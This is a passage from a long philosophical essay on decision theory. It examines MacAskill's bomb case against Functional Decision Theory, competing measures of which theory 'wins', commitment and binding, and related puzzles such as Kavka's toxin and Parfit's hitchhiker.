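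The choice can reverse the result. Achmiz remarks that, in the room, he would sooner doubt the story about a nearly perfect predictor than the bomb in front of him. Suppose, then, that we go back to a time when it isn't certain that the predictor will be responsible for what is in the box. The agent will face MacAskill's predictor with probability r, and otherwise somebody else will put a bomb in Left regardless of any forecast and make everything look as if the predictor had done it.

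A Left-taker who faces the predictor burns with probability e, and one who faces the other bomber burns for certain. Her expected cost is

r × eD + (1 − r) × D

At MacAskill's error rate the first term is negligible, so the sum is about (1 − r)D. A Right-taker pays $100 in either case, unless the predictor errs and leaves Left empty, so her expected cost is almost exactly $100. The Left-taker's policy is therefore better only if 1 − r is less than about 100/D, which is 1 in 100,000 if D is $10 million.

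| Chance that the bomb is there regardless (1 − r) | Left-taker's expected cost | Right-taker's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $100 |

The predictor's error rate could be a billion times higher or lower without noticeably changing these figures, because nearly all the danger comes from the other bomber. In the fine version, where the stakes are lower and the predictor makes more mistakes, the Left-taker's policy remains the better one under more doubt, as long as the chance of an unconditional fine is below about 9 percent.

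An agent who reasons from this earlier standpoint may therefore take Right for reasons that a defender of FDT would have to respect. She compares policies by their prospects, as UDT requires, and finds it too dangerous to take Left when the bomb is visible. Her reasoning doesn't rely on Guaranteed Payoffs or on what she can see in the box. Defenders get their result only if they start from a point at which the predictor's role is already settled but the contents of the box are not.

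The defenders have a good reply if the agent can tell the two kinds of bomb apart. Her policy can then be to take Left when the predictor planted the bomb and Right when anyone else did. The other bomber costs her $100 however she responds to the predictor, so that cost cancels out and the original comparison holds whatever the value of r. She takes account of who planted the bomb just as MacAskill takes account of which sandwich he prefers. MacAskill stipulates that his agent knows where the bomb came from, which rules out lookalikes in his case. Any real case would involve possible lookalikes, and real evidence about a predictor is unlikely to bring the chance of one below 1 in 100,000.

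The starting point can matter even when the agent knows for certain who planted the bomb. Suppose she might have met a different predictor, one who plants no bombs but charges $10,000 to anyone who would take Left on seeing one of the first predictor's bombs. Let s be the chance, before she learns which predictor she has met, that it is the second. A Left-taker's expected cost is about s × $10,000 and a Right-taker's is about (1 − s) × $100, so the Left-taker's policy is better only if s is below 1 in 101. If s is 1 in 10, the expected cost is about $1,000 for a Left-taker and $90 for a Right-taker.

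Now she finds a bomb and knows for certain that it came from the first predictor. If her prior starts after she learned which predictor she had met, she should take Left. If it starts before, she should take Right, to avoid a charge from a predictor she never met.

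## What it means for a decision theory to win

Defenders of FDT often say that it wins, meaning that its followers get more utility than followers of CDT or EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares give this as their main reason for believing the theory. Checking which agents end up better off cannot settle the bomb case without agreement on where a prior should start, because the result depends on which agents one counts and when one starts counting.

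### The measures in the FDT paper

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects the passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT yields more utility, and finds several different measures among them. These measures give different results in the bomb case.

| Measure | Policy that does better in the bomb case |
|---|---|
| Utility over a lifetime | Left-taker's, if counting starts before the prediction |
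| Average over repeated runs | Left-taker's if each run starts with the prediction, Right-taker's if each run starts with a bomb in view |
| Expected utility | Left-taker's before she looks, Right-taker's once she has seen a bomb |
| Utility in practice | Unknown, since nobody has met such a predictor |
| Performance in "fair" problems | Depends on which of the other measures defines performance |
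| Utility in worlds other than the agent's own | Left-taker's, if those are the worlds where she finds Left empty |

The lifetime measure is MacAskill's interpretation. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to it when they write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents "get more of what they want out of life". MacAskill replies that his hopes for a daughter would depend on what he knew. If a long-dead predictor had filled some opaque boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT, but if he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. Likewise, a parent who hasn't looked in the Left box should hope the daughter is a Left-taker, but one who has seen the bomb should hope she takes Right.

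The daughter argument also appeals to good news, which is EDT's standard. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise EDT agents for "managing the news" when they give up harmless smoking because smoking would be a bad sign. In that case too, a parent would be glad to hear that their daughter didn't smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this makes giving up smoking rational. They can answer that following FDT brings about good results, while giving up smoking only indicates them. But then their argument relies on FDT's own account of what depends on what, and the parent's hopes give it no further support.

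The paper's closest thing to a definition of "utility achieved" is the average over repeated runs. An agent who takes Left and burns can't play again, so the runs must involve different agents with the same policy. The definition also doesn't specify where a run begins.

Yudkowsky and Soares write of transparent Newcomb that FDT agents "achieve more utility in expectation". MacAskill complains that they never say when this expectation applies. They fairly clearly mean before the agent sees the boxes, since their reason is that FDT agents almost always find the million there. But their general formula for expected utility leaves open how an agent should imagine taking an act, and decision theories differ on this. They quote the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that decision theories differ over the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate actions. If he is right, an agent following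 any of these theories maximises expected utility as that theory defines it, and nobody can use expected utility to choose between the theories without first choosing a perspective.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn to utility "in practice" because they don't think dominance is a neutral test. One act dominates another if it is better in some circumstances and worse in none. They point out that each theory has its own notion of dominance, because each has its own way of working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Practice can't settle the bomb case, however, since nobody has ever been in it. MacAskill adds that nobody constantly calculates by CDT, EDT or FDT, and that the most useful method for people is a collection of rough rules.

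The claim about fair problems applies when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. Even if the bomb case is fair in this sense, we still have to decide whether doing well means getting a good result on average or getting one once the agent faces the bomb.

The passage about other worlds is the most relevant to MacAskill's case. It comes from a problem in which a blackmailer has a computer program that, once started, will cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that 9 times in 10,000 she wrongly predicts that somebody who would refuse will pay. Refusers then lose $900 on average, while payers always lose $1,000. The FDT agent refuses, even with the blackmail letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky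 and Soares accept that this can mean low utility "in the world corresponding to her actual observations". So they had already accepted a case with the structure of MacAskill's, with $1,000,000 at stake in place of a life. They add that FDT tells her to pay if the error rate is slightly higher. (They give the higher rate as 0.011 percent, apparently a slip for 0.11 percent, at which refusers would lose $1,100 on average.)

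MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge a decision theory by the utility it gets in other worlds, and he notes that CDT and EDT could also do well by that standard if one picked different worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge at the end of their paper that they don't yet know, formally, "what optimality consists in".

### Acts, agents and procedures

MacAskill thinks some of this confusion comes from not saying what is supposed to be winning. He borrows the term "evaluative focal point" from moral philosophy for whatever a theory evaluates, such as an act, a person's character, a motive, a belief or a set of rules. A theory can also evaluate one thing by way of another. For example, the philosopher Brad Hooker's version of rule-consequentialism judges sets of rules by their consequences, then judges acts by whether they conform to the best set. On this view, the right act can have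 worse consequences than another available act.

He also distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes something right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing. In chess, the standard for winning is to checkmate the opponent's king. But a player who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules such as opening with the king's pawn, not bringing the queen out too early, and valuing a rook above a bishop. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still do more good by following simple rules such as "almost never lie" than by calculating.

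Given these distinctions, "the Left-taker has the better policy" and "taking Right is the better act" can both be true, because the first is about a rule's prospects before the prediction and the second is about an act's result once the bomb is in view. No agent can have both advantages, though, since a Left-taker's policy includes taking Left even when the bomb is in it.

The chess example explains why a rule and a standard can differ, but it doesn't establish which should govern the choice in front of the bomb. A player who can checkmate by bringing her queen out early should do it, because the rule against early queen moves was only a means of winning. This seems to favour MacAskill, since an agent who sees a bomb could set aside the Left-taker's policy for the same reason. But the player's willingness to break her rule didn't affect how she reached her position, while the agent's willingness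 to take Right on seeing a bomb is very probably why there is one.

MacAskill concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure is best to run and then judge acts by whether they conform to it. If so, he says, FDT isn't really a rival to CDT and EDT, whose supporters offer them as standards for judging acts directly. But Yudkowsky and Soares also present FDT as "the normative principle for action" and say that the agent holding the blackmail letter should refuse, which doesn't fit this interpretation. They could claim only that FDT is a good procedure to have, and many of their critics would agree that this is sometimes true. But they would then be giving up the claim that it is rational to take Left after seeing the bomb.

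### Everyone who enters and everyone who sees a bomb

Suppose that a trillion trillion Left-takers and as many Right-takers enter MacAskill's room, each with her own pair of boxes, and that the predictor makes exactly the expected number of mistakes. One Left-taker finds a bomb and burns, and the rest leave without paying. One Right-taker finds Left empty, and the rest find a bomb and pay $100.

Left-takers do far better on average than Right-takers among everyone who enters, if we put any ordinary dollar value on a small risk of death. But among those who see a bomb, the only Left-taker does worse than every Right-taker. The ranking reverses in the same way in the version with a $1,000 fine.

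There is a good statistical argument for counting everyone who enters. Suppose a vaccine prevents nearly all infections but makes the few that still occur more dangerous. If researchers compared only infected people, the vaccine would look harmful, because the comparison would leave out everyone it had protected. Counting only agents who see a bomb likewise leaves out nearly all the Left-takers. A proper comparison would assign the policies at random before the prediction and count every agent.

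But a doctor with an infected patient needs to know which treatment works best for people who are already infected, not whether the vaccine was a good idea, so she should look at a trial that includes only infected people. In the bomb case, the corresponding trial would randomly assign people who can see a bomb to Left or Right. Those assigned Right would pay $100, and those assigned Left would die.

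A defender of FDT can object that random assignment in this second trial would override the agents' own policies, so their acts would no longer match the predictions. The trial would measure the effect of forcing an act on somebody, whereas an agent who chooses for herself carries out the policy that the predictor examined. A causal decision theorist can object that the trial of policies assigns them before the prediction, which an agent who already sees the bomb can't do. Each trial is a fair test of something, but the two sides disagree about which one resembles the agent's choice, so neither provides a neutral comparison.

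### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers had argued for decades before the bomb case about whether ending up richer shows that a choice was rational. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis, a two-boxer, says that one-boxers taunt his side with the question in the title. He replies that two-boxers never had a chance to take a million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had reached the same conclusion in 1978, that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward.

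Lewis then concludes that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral too. He imagines a predictor who leaves the million only for people who will make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT, and who convinces them that it has predicted correctly. If one-boxing were irrational according to EDT, it would be an almost certain sign of a million, so EDT would recommend it. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If neither choice were irrational, there would never be a million, and EDT would recommend two-boxing for the extra thousand. So the problem is impossible, and an EDT agent can't expect, at the time of choice, that the predictor has richly rewarded the act she considers irrational. Lewis judges the debate a standoff.

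EDT becomes open to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument when the agent can see what is in the boxes. In transparent Newcomb, EDT agents take both boxes and usually find no million, just as CDT agents do. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* cites this against the common view that EDT is the theory for people who accept such arguments. In the bomb case, EDT agents pay $100 almost every time, so a defender of EDT needs an answer to the argument as much as Lewis did.

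An FDT agent is in roughly the position Lewis described for EDT agents in Newcomb's problem. If a predictor announces a large reward for a certain response, FDT will recommend that response, so before seeing any evidence, its followers can't expect to be poorer for choosing well. But a Left-taker who finds a bomb knows that she would be better off taking Right, even though taking Right is irrational by FDT's standard. Lewis allowed that irrationality by EDT's standard could be richly rewarded "by surprise", and finding the bomb is an extreme case of such a surprise.

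The evidentialists Arif Ahmed and Huw Price restated the taunt in 2012 as an argument from foresight. Everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has the higher average return, so CDT commits people to a choice that will foreseeably do worse. In the bomb case, this argument favours Left if the agent applies it before she looks. Once she has seen the bomb, she can foresee that Left will do worse, so it favours Right.

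### Who is facing the same choice?

The causalist's usual reply is that the comparison is unfair because the agents had different options. In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz illustrates this with smaller sums. One-boxers mostly choose between $100 and $110, and two-boxers mostly choose between nothing and $10. The one-boxers end up with more money but would have had even more by taking both boxes. In the bomb case, most Left-takers choose between a free box and a $100 fee, while most Right-takers choose between a $100 fee and a painful death.

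In a later post, Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but nobody would count this as evidence for CDT.

FDT's defenders can reply that Schwarz's host acts on what the guests have endorsed, while MacAskill's predictor acts on what the agent would choose. A closer parallel would be a host who serves rat meat only to guests he expects to pay for something else. Guests who would eat the rat meat nearly always get the good menu. In this version, it is much less obvious that we can learn nothing about the guests' choices from the quality of their dinners, but it is still hard to believe that a guest who is served rat meat should eat it.

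Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explores the issue through a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes, adapted from Gibbard and Harper. Neither woman found the million, while a player called Fred found it and left the extra $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake. Chloe points out that he ended up richer than Erica, so by Erica's standard his wealth should count as evidence that he chose well.

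Erica replies, following Ahmed, that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence. By her rule, people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. An evidentialist can therefore cite the riches of one-boxers to defend one-boxing when the box is opaque, and ignore Fred's riches when it is transparent. In the bomb case, likewise, a Left-taker who sees an empty box and a Right-taker who sees a bomb have different evidence, so the difference between their results doesn't show that either chose badly. A defender of FDT has to reject Erica's rule, because most of the Left-takers' advantage comes from people who found the box empty.

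Frank Arntzenius tried in 2008 to turn the "why ain'cha rich?" taunt against EDT with a series of baseball bets. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An EDT bettor prefers winning $2 if she hears that she will win, and losing $1 if she hears that she will lose, so she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A CDT bettor always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. Schwarz uses the example to argue that the taunt proves too much, since here it would count against EDT.

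Ahmed and Price objected that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong population of bets. If one separates the bets by what the bettor heard, the Red Sox bets do better both among people who heard they would win and among people who heard they would lose. They do worse overall because most of them lose. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and the bomb case has nearly the same pattern. Right-takers do better among agents who see a bomb, and Left-takers and Right-takers do equally well among agents who find Left empty. Left-takers still do better overall because so few of them see a bomb. Anyone who follows Ahmed and Price in separating the cases by the agent's evidence will therefore side with the Right-takers.

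### Money received and money earned

With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, Erica, who one-boxes, averages $900,000 over many games, and Chloe, who two-boxes, averages $101,000. Chloe would like some connection between rationality and wealth, so she looks for a fairer comparison. Her first idea is to give both players the same opportunities, by asking how a one-boxer would do if she found the million only as often as a two-boxer does. In the version of the bomb case with the fine, this means asking how a Left-taker would do if she saw the fine 99 percent of the time. She would lose $990 on average, ten times as much as a Right-taker. Erica objects that the predictor would then have to be wrong about the Left-taker 99 percent of the time. In a game with a good predictor, one can equalise the opportunities only by supposing that one player has become unpredictable.

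Chloe eventually proposes measuring the wealth that people create through their choices and ignoring what they receive beforehand. A man who inherits a fortune and invests it badly may still be richer than a good investor. On this view, Erica inherits a million dollars from the predictor in most games and Chloe inherits little, but Erica then wastes $1,000 while Chloe wastes nothing.

For an agent who can see the fine, this measure gives the same result as CDT and EDT, since taking Right leaves her $900 better off than taking Left would. Gallow applies it to single choices, but one can also average it over everything the agent might find. A Right-taker saves $900 in the 99 percent of cases where she sees the fine and $100 in the other 1 percent, where she takes the empty Left box, for an average saving of $892. A Left-taker saves $100 in 99 percent of cases and loses $900 in 1 percent, for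 an average saving of only $90, yet she ends up $89 richer on average than the Right-taker.

This measure is hard to accept as a way of scoring policies, because it credits the Right-taker with escaping a fine that she would rarely have seen if she had been unwilling to pay to avoid it. A causalist can answer that an agent who already faces the fine isn't choosing whether to see it. That is a good reason to apply the measure to single acts, as Gallow does, but a defender of FDT has no reason to accept that restriction.

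### Schwarz's engineer

In his 2018 essay, Schwarz argues that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success, on the environment, and on what the agents care about. Someone who already faces blackmail does better by following CDT. But people who would refuse to give in may face blackmail less often, and Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count this. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should choose to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime.

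An engineer who builds an agent for MacAskill's Bomb case before the predictor makes its forecast should build one that takes Left. If the bomb is already in the Left box and she is building a replacement to send in, she should build one that takes Right. If her agent will live among people who give FDT agents terrible options and CDT agents excellent ones, she should avoid FDT. So we can't infer from what she should build which theory of rational choice is correct, unless there is a reason to prefer one environment and one starting time.

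The engineer can also change what the agent wants. Schwarz says that a CDT agent with a strong sense of pride may prefer ruin to giving in to a blackmailer, and that blackmailers will leave such an agent alone. He would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. This agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise. To get the Left-taker's advantage by changing preferences, the engineer would need an agent who would rather burn than pay $100. This preference would very probably save the agent $100, but by the engineer's own values it would be a strange one to give anyone.

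Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents fare worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent in his position would therefore have children, while a CDT agent would decline and be happier. One commenter replies that FDT still does better because it makes the man more likely to exist. The disagreement is again about whom to count, since CDT does better among men who exist and face the choice, and the commenter's reply works only if one also counts those who might never have been born.

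In the comments on his essay, Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He would rather compare how well the theories do in many different decision problems, ignoring how an agent came to face each one. By this test, the agent in front of the bomb should take Right. Schwarz admits he can't prove his test is better.

### Does each theory win by its own measure?

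In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues more generally that the theories disagree about which kind of utility matters, so anyone who declares a winner by one theory's standard is assuming the point in dispute. A defender of FDT can say that it gets the most utility that depends on the agent's algorithm, but a defender of CDT can say that it gets the most utility that the agent causes, and a defender of EDT that it gets the most utility that the agent's choice is evidence for.

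The essay's smoking lesion example is less convincing. Bentham's Bulldog says that EDT agents do best in this problem because they are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. But smoking is harmless in the problem, and EDT agents refuse to smoke whether or not they have the lesion. Unless people with the lesion are less likely to adopt EDT, EDT agents will get cancer as often as anyone else and miss the pleasure of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly note that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated.

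The charge of circularity doesn't apply to the counts themselves, because anyone can add up the losses of everyone who enters MacAskill's room, or of everyone who sees a bomb, without a theory about what would have happened if they had acted differently. Supporters of CDT and FDT can agree that Left-takers do better among all who enter and that Right-takers do better among those who see a bomb. The circularity arises when either side treats one count as the test of rational choice.

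FDT's critics sometimes make this move too. MacAskill says that FDT does very poorly at getting utility however one makes that idea precise, and gives the bomb case as his example. His claim is too strong, because in that case an agent who takes Left has higher expected utility before the prediction is made. Bentham's Bulldog says that CDT and EDT agents leave the bomb case with more utility "when they're in this situation", which is true only if the situation starts once the agent has seen the bomb.

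The charge still weakens the case for FDT more than the case against it, because FDT's defenders rely more heavily on winning. Lewis conceded that two-boxers were poorer but denied that this proved anything. Schwarz and MacAskill would reject FDT's advice about the bomb even if nobody had compared the theories' winnings, because they find it absurd to choose a certain and terrible loss over a small one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some of FDT's advice looks odd, but they argue that we should accept it because FDT succeeds at getting utility. In the bomb case, that argument can persuade only someone who already agrees to count the agents who never saw a bomb.

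## From a good commitment to a rational act

An agent who can bind herself to Left early enough should do so, and FDT's critics agree. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who finds it crazy to take Left in front of the bomb, accepts that it is good to be disposed to refuse a blackmailer who can predict refusals, but holds that paying becomes rational once the threat has arrived. FDT's defenders argue that if it is good to be committed to Left, it is also rational to take it.

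### Binding at three times

The three theories stop favouring the commitment at different moments. In the version with a $1,000 fine and a 1 percent error rate, the agent might have a device that she can set to Left or Right. If she finds the fine in Left, the device makes her take the box it is set to. The predictor allows for the device, so its forecast of what she will do if she finds the fine is still 99 percent accurate.

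If she sets the device before the prediction, her setting influences the forecast, so her expected costs are those of the two policies, $10 for Left and $99 for Right. All three theories favour Left, and a CDT agent would pay up to $89 for the device because without it she would take Right. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe a CDT agent who would "leap at" the chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast. She would scorn a chance to bind herself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since that would not improve her health.

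Now suppose the predictor has made its forecast but the agent hasn't looked in the box. Let b be her probability that it holds the fine. A CDT agent knows that she can't change what is in the box, so her expected cost is b × $1,000 if she sets the device to Left and b × $100 if she sets it to Right. Right is cheaper for any b above zero. An EDT agent treats her setting as evidence about the forecast. If she sets the device to Left, the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty, so her expected costs are still $10 for Left and $99 for Right. An FDT agent gets the same figures, because the predictor's model of her would have produced the same setting.

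After seeing the fine, EDT and CDT agents agree that Left costs $1,000 and Right costs $100. Only the FDT agent still compares $10 with $99.

| When she can bind herself | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Left ($10 against $99) | Left ($10 against $99) | Left ($10 against $99) |
| After the prediction, before looking | Right (b × $100 against b × $1,000) | Left ($10 against $99) | Left ($10 against $99) |
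| After seeing the fine | Right ($100 against $1,000) | Right ($100 against $1,000) | Left ($10 against $99) |

The pattern is the same with a bomb, as long as death is a loss below the break-even figure.

An EDT agent can foresee that she will change her mind when she looks. Suppose she has no commitment device but can keep the box covered. If she looks, she will pay $100 whenever she sees the fine, so her expected cost is $99. If she takes Left without looking, her expected cost is $10. She would therefore pay up to $89 not to look. A CDT agent who expects to find the fine 99 percent of the time would pay up to $1 to look, because she might find Left empty and save the fee. Looking makes no difference to an FDT agent, who takes Left either way. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that its followers never assign information a negative value and have no need to bind themselves.

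The EDT agent's plan requires a slightly different predictor, one that forecasts which box she would take if Left held the fine, whether or not she looked. If the predictor forecasts only how she would respond to a fine she can see, covering the box is a mistake. She would still pay if she saw the fine, so the predictor has very probably put it in Left, and taking Left without looking would cost her about $990 on average. The device avoids this problem because it controls what she does when she sees the fine.

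### Commitments that come too late

A CDT agent's commitment covers only predictions made after the agent commits. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, discusses an example from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150. The agent can stop the damage by paying $100, and the researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can alter itself so that it will never pay. If p is the probability that the researcher releases the virus, the expected cost is 150p dollars if the agent alters itself and 100p dollars if it doesn't. Because the researcher predicts from the original code, a CDT agent treats p as fixed and doesn't alter itself.

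MacAskill's predictor is long dead, so its forecast may be older than any commitment the agent has made. Meacham (2010) points out in *Binding and Its Consequences* that a CDT agent who can bind herself at any time in her life still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem if the prediction was made before her birth. The agent in front of the bomb may likewise never have been able to commit herself in time. Decision theorists on LessWrong use "Son-of-CDT" for what a CDT agent would turn herself into if she could. It behaves much like an FDT agent towards predictions made after the change and like a CDT agent towards older ones.

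Barnett tries to remove this limit while still evaluating acts causally. Under "policy-based causal decision theory", the agent evaluates each act by what having the corresponding policy would cause. Barnett treats the policy as something physical, such as source code or an arrangement of neurons, that existed before the prediction and caused both the prediction and the act. The agent also ignores anything she observed between the forming of the policy and the act. The theory therefore recommends Left in the bomb case, by the same calculation as the ex ante comparison.

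An ordinary causal decision theorist will reply that the agent can't now cause her neurons to have been different before the prediction. Barnett holds that in choosing to one-box she also chooses "to have been" the kind of agent who one-boxes, but a two-boxer has no reason to grant this. Because the theory has the agent ignore what she has seen, it also implies that she should pay after tails in a case like the coin toss that she never agreed to. Barnett accepts this result but admits to having no compelling argument for it.

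### Whether a theory should choose itself

In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski argues that these differences favour FDT. MacAskill had said that CDT and EDT can also claim to do best by some standard. Demski answers that if followers of CDT or EDT could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would pick FDT by their own standards in many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, and that a follower of FDT would pick it too.

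Brian Skyrms had already asked in 1982 when a decision rule recommends adopting itself, and Meacham works out the answer for CDT and EDT. EDT fails to recommend itself in transparent Newcomb, where an EDT agent expects committed one-boxers to end up richer than she will. CDT can fail to recommend itself even without a predictor. In one example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before, and God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so Eve, following CDT, takes every piece and is expelled. She would have done far better with a rule of stopping after 100 pieces.

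Meacham thinks it is a nice feature for a rule to recommend itself, but he doesn't require it in every case. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads and that she will soon forget this should prefer her later self to bet on heads, whatever that self then believes. This doesn't discredit her decision theory, because her later self will have worse information. An EDT agent can't excuse her change of mind about the bomb this way, since she knows more after looking than before.

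Even so, if following a theory would lead an agent to adopt another theory, that is only weak evidence against the first. A CDT agent would switch to FDT because switching causes more favorable predictions, but she need not think that FDT identifies the right acts. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an absurd rule of always picking the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor paid a million dollars to anyone who adopted this rule, CDT and FDT agents would both have good reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this problem unfair because it rewards a procedure rather than an act. But then FDT recommends itself only when we exclude such problems.

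A bad rule can also recommend itself. For example, "Never change your rule, and otherwise take the option that comes first alphabetically" does so in every situation. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed theories that imply people should stop following them, and denied that this alone makes a theory false. Demski's argument might help someone choose between theories whose advice she already finds plausible, but it gives little reason to accept FDT to a reader who rejects it because of its verdict on the bomb case.

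### If it was rational to adopt, is it rational to carry out?

The disputed step is that carrying out a policy is rational if adopting it was. Examples of agents who bind themselves and then take Left cannot establish this. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz compares such an agent to an automaton. The agent made a rational decision when she bound herself, but she makes no decision in front of the boxes.

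Barnett gives a counterexample to a related principle, that if it is rational to commit to something, it is rational to act as though one had committed to it. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets a $100 discount if she registered her interest last year, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is the probability that she registered, her expected gain from joining is 100p − 50 dollars, so she should join only if p is at least one half. Registering and then joining was the best plan, but she shouldn't join now if she probably forgot to register.

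FDT's defenders can accept this, because the discount depends on what she did last year, while the predictor's forecast depends on what she would do in front of the bomb. They need only the narrower principle that you should carry out a policy if its benefits depended on your being someone who would carry it out.

An example from Bentham's Bulldog tests the narrower principle. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor with 99.9 percent accuracy will wake you only if it forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Let W be the value of waking and L the loss from cutting off the leg. People who would cut can expect 0.999 × (W − L), and people who would refuse can expect 0.001 × W, so cutting is the better policy if W is more than about 1.001 times L. In that case, FDT requires you to cut off your leg after thirty years awake. The defenders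 can't call the bad result rare, because people with this policy lose a leg 999 times in a thousand. But those people were at least woken in return, whereas a Left-taker who burns gets nothing for it.

Parfit denied that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it must be rational to act on it. In a case he took from Thomas Schelling, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then tells the robber to go ahead and kill them because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. On this view, an agent could rationally turn herself into a Left-taker before the prediction, but she would still act irrationally if she then took a box with a bomb in it.

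Barnett replies that the drugged man's later behaviour is rational because it belongs to the best available plan. This seems strained, since a man who begs a robber to shoot his children is not acting on a plan. The robber also responds to a visible change in the man, while MacAskill's predictor responds to what the agent would do. If the drug had worn off without the robber noticing, the man could have gone back to acting sensibly and kept most of the benefit. But an agent who would go back to taking Right on seeing a bomb gets no benefit from having planned to take Left.

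### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, comes closer to the bomb case. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, before you would drink. You don't have to drink to keep the money, and you may not hypnotise yourself or arrange a penalty for not drinking. Kavka argued that you can't simply decide to have the intention, because you know that tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and good reason not to.

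One response is to promise yourself that you will drink. But *resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009) points out that the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. The post then suggests a forward-looking reason to drink. Drinking shows you that you can rely on your own resolutions, which may be very useful in later puzzles of this kind. The agent in the bomb case can't use this reason, because MacAskill stipulates that nobody has predicted any of her later choices, and if she takes Left she won't live to make any.

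David Gauthier thought it could be rational to drink the toxin. His test, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), is whether the agent can expect to do better by continuing with her plan than if she had never adopted it. The drinker passes, because a day's illness and $1 million are better than neither. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker problem also passes. A driver rescues her from the desert only because he can tell that she will pay him once she is home, so she would have died without the plan to pay.

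A Left-taker who sees a bomb fails Gauthier's test. She burns if she continues with her plan, but would have lost only $100 if she had never adopted it. Gauthier treated threats the same way. A threat may have been worth making, but once it has failed to deter, the person who made it may be worse off carrying it out than if she had never made it. So although Gauthier is a leading defender of carrying out good plans, his view does not support taking Left when the bomb is visible. The predictor would foresee that an agent who follows his test will take Right, and she would pay the $100 fee like any other Right-taker.

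Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), fits FDT better. A resolute agent keeps to a plan she has adopted, even when she would choose differently if she considered only what lies ahead. If she has resolved to take Left, she takes it. Meacham notes, however, that theories like Gauthier's and McClennen's require the agent to have made a plan or commitment earlier. They do not apply to an agent who never considered the matter until she saw the bomb.

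### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's own proposal doesn't need an earlier plan. He begins with a defence of standard decision theory by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who say of cases like Satan's apple that Eve's trouble lies in her inability to bind herself. Meacham answers that this amounts to saying that she would be all right in some other situation. It would be a good excuse if every rule led an unbound agent to disaster, but some rules don't. He constructs one by having the agent do what she would have bound herself to do. Let s be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem. The agent picks the strategy that maximises

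sum over all possible worlds w of ic(w : s) × iu(w)

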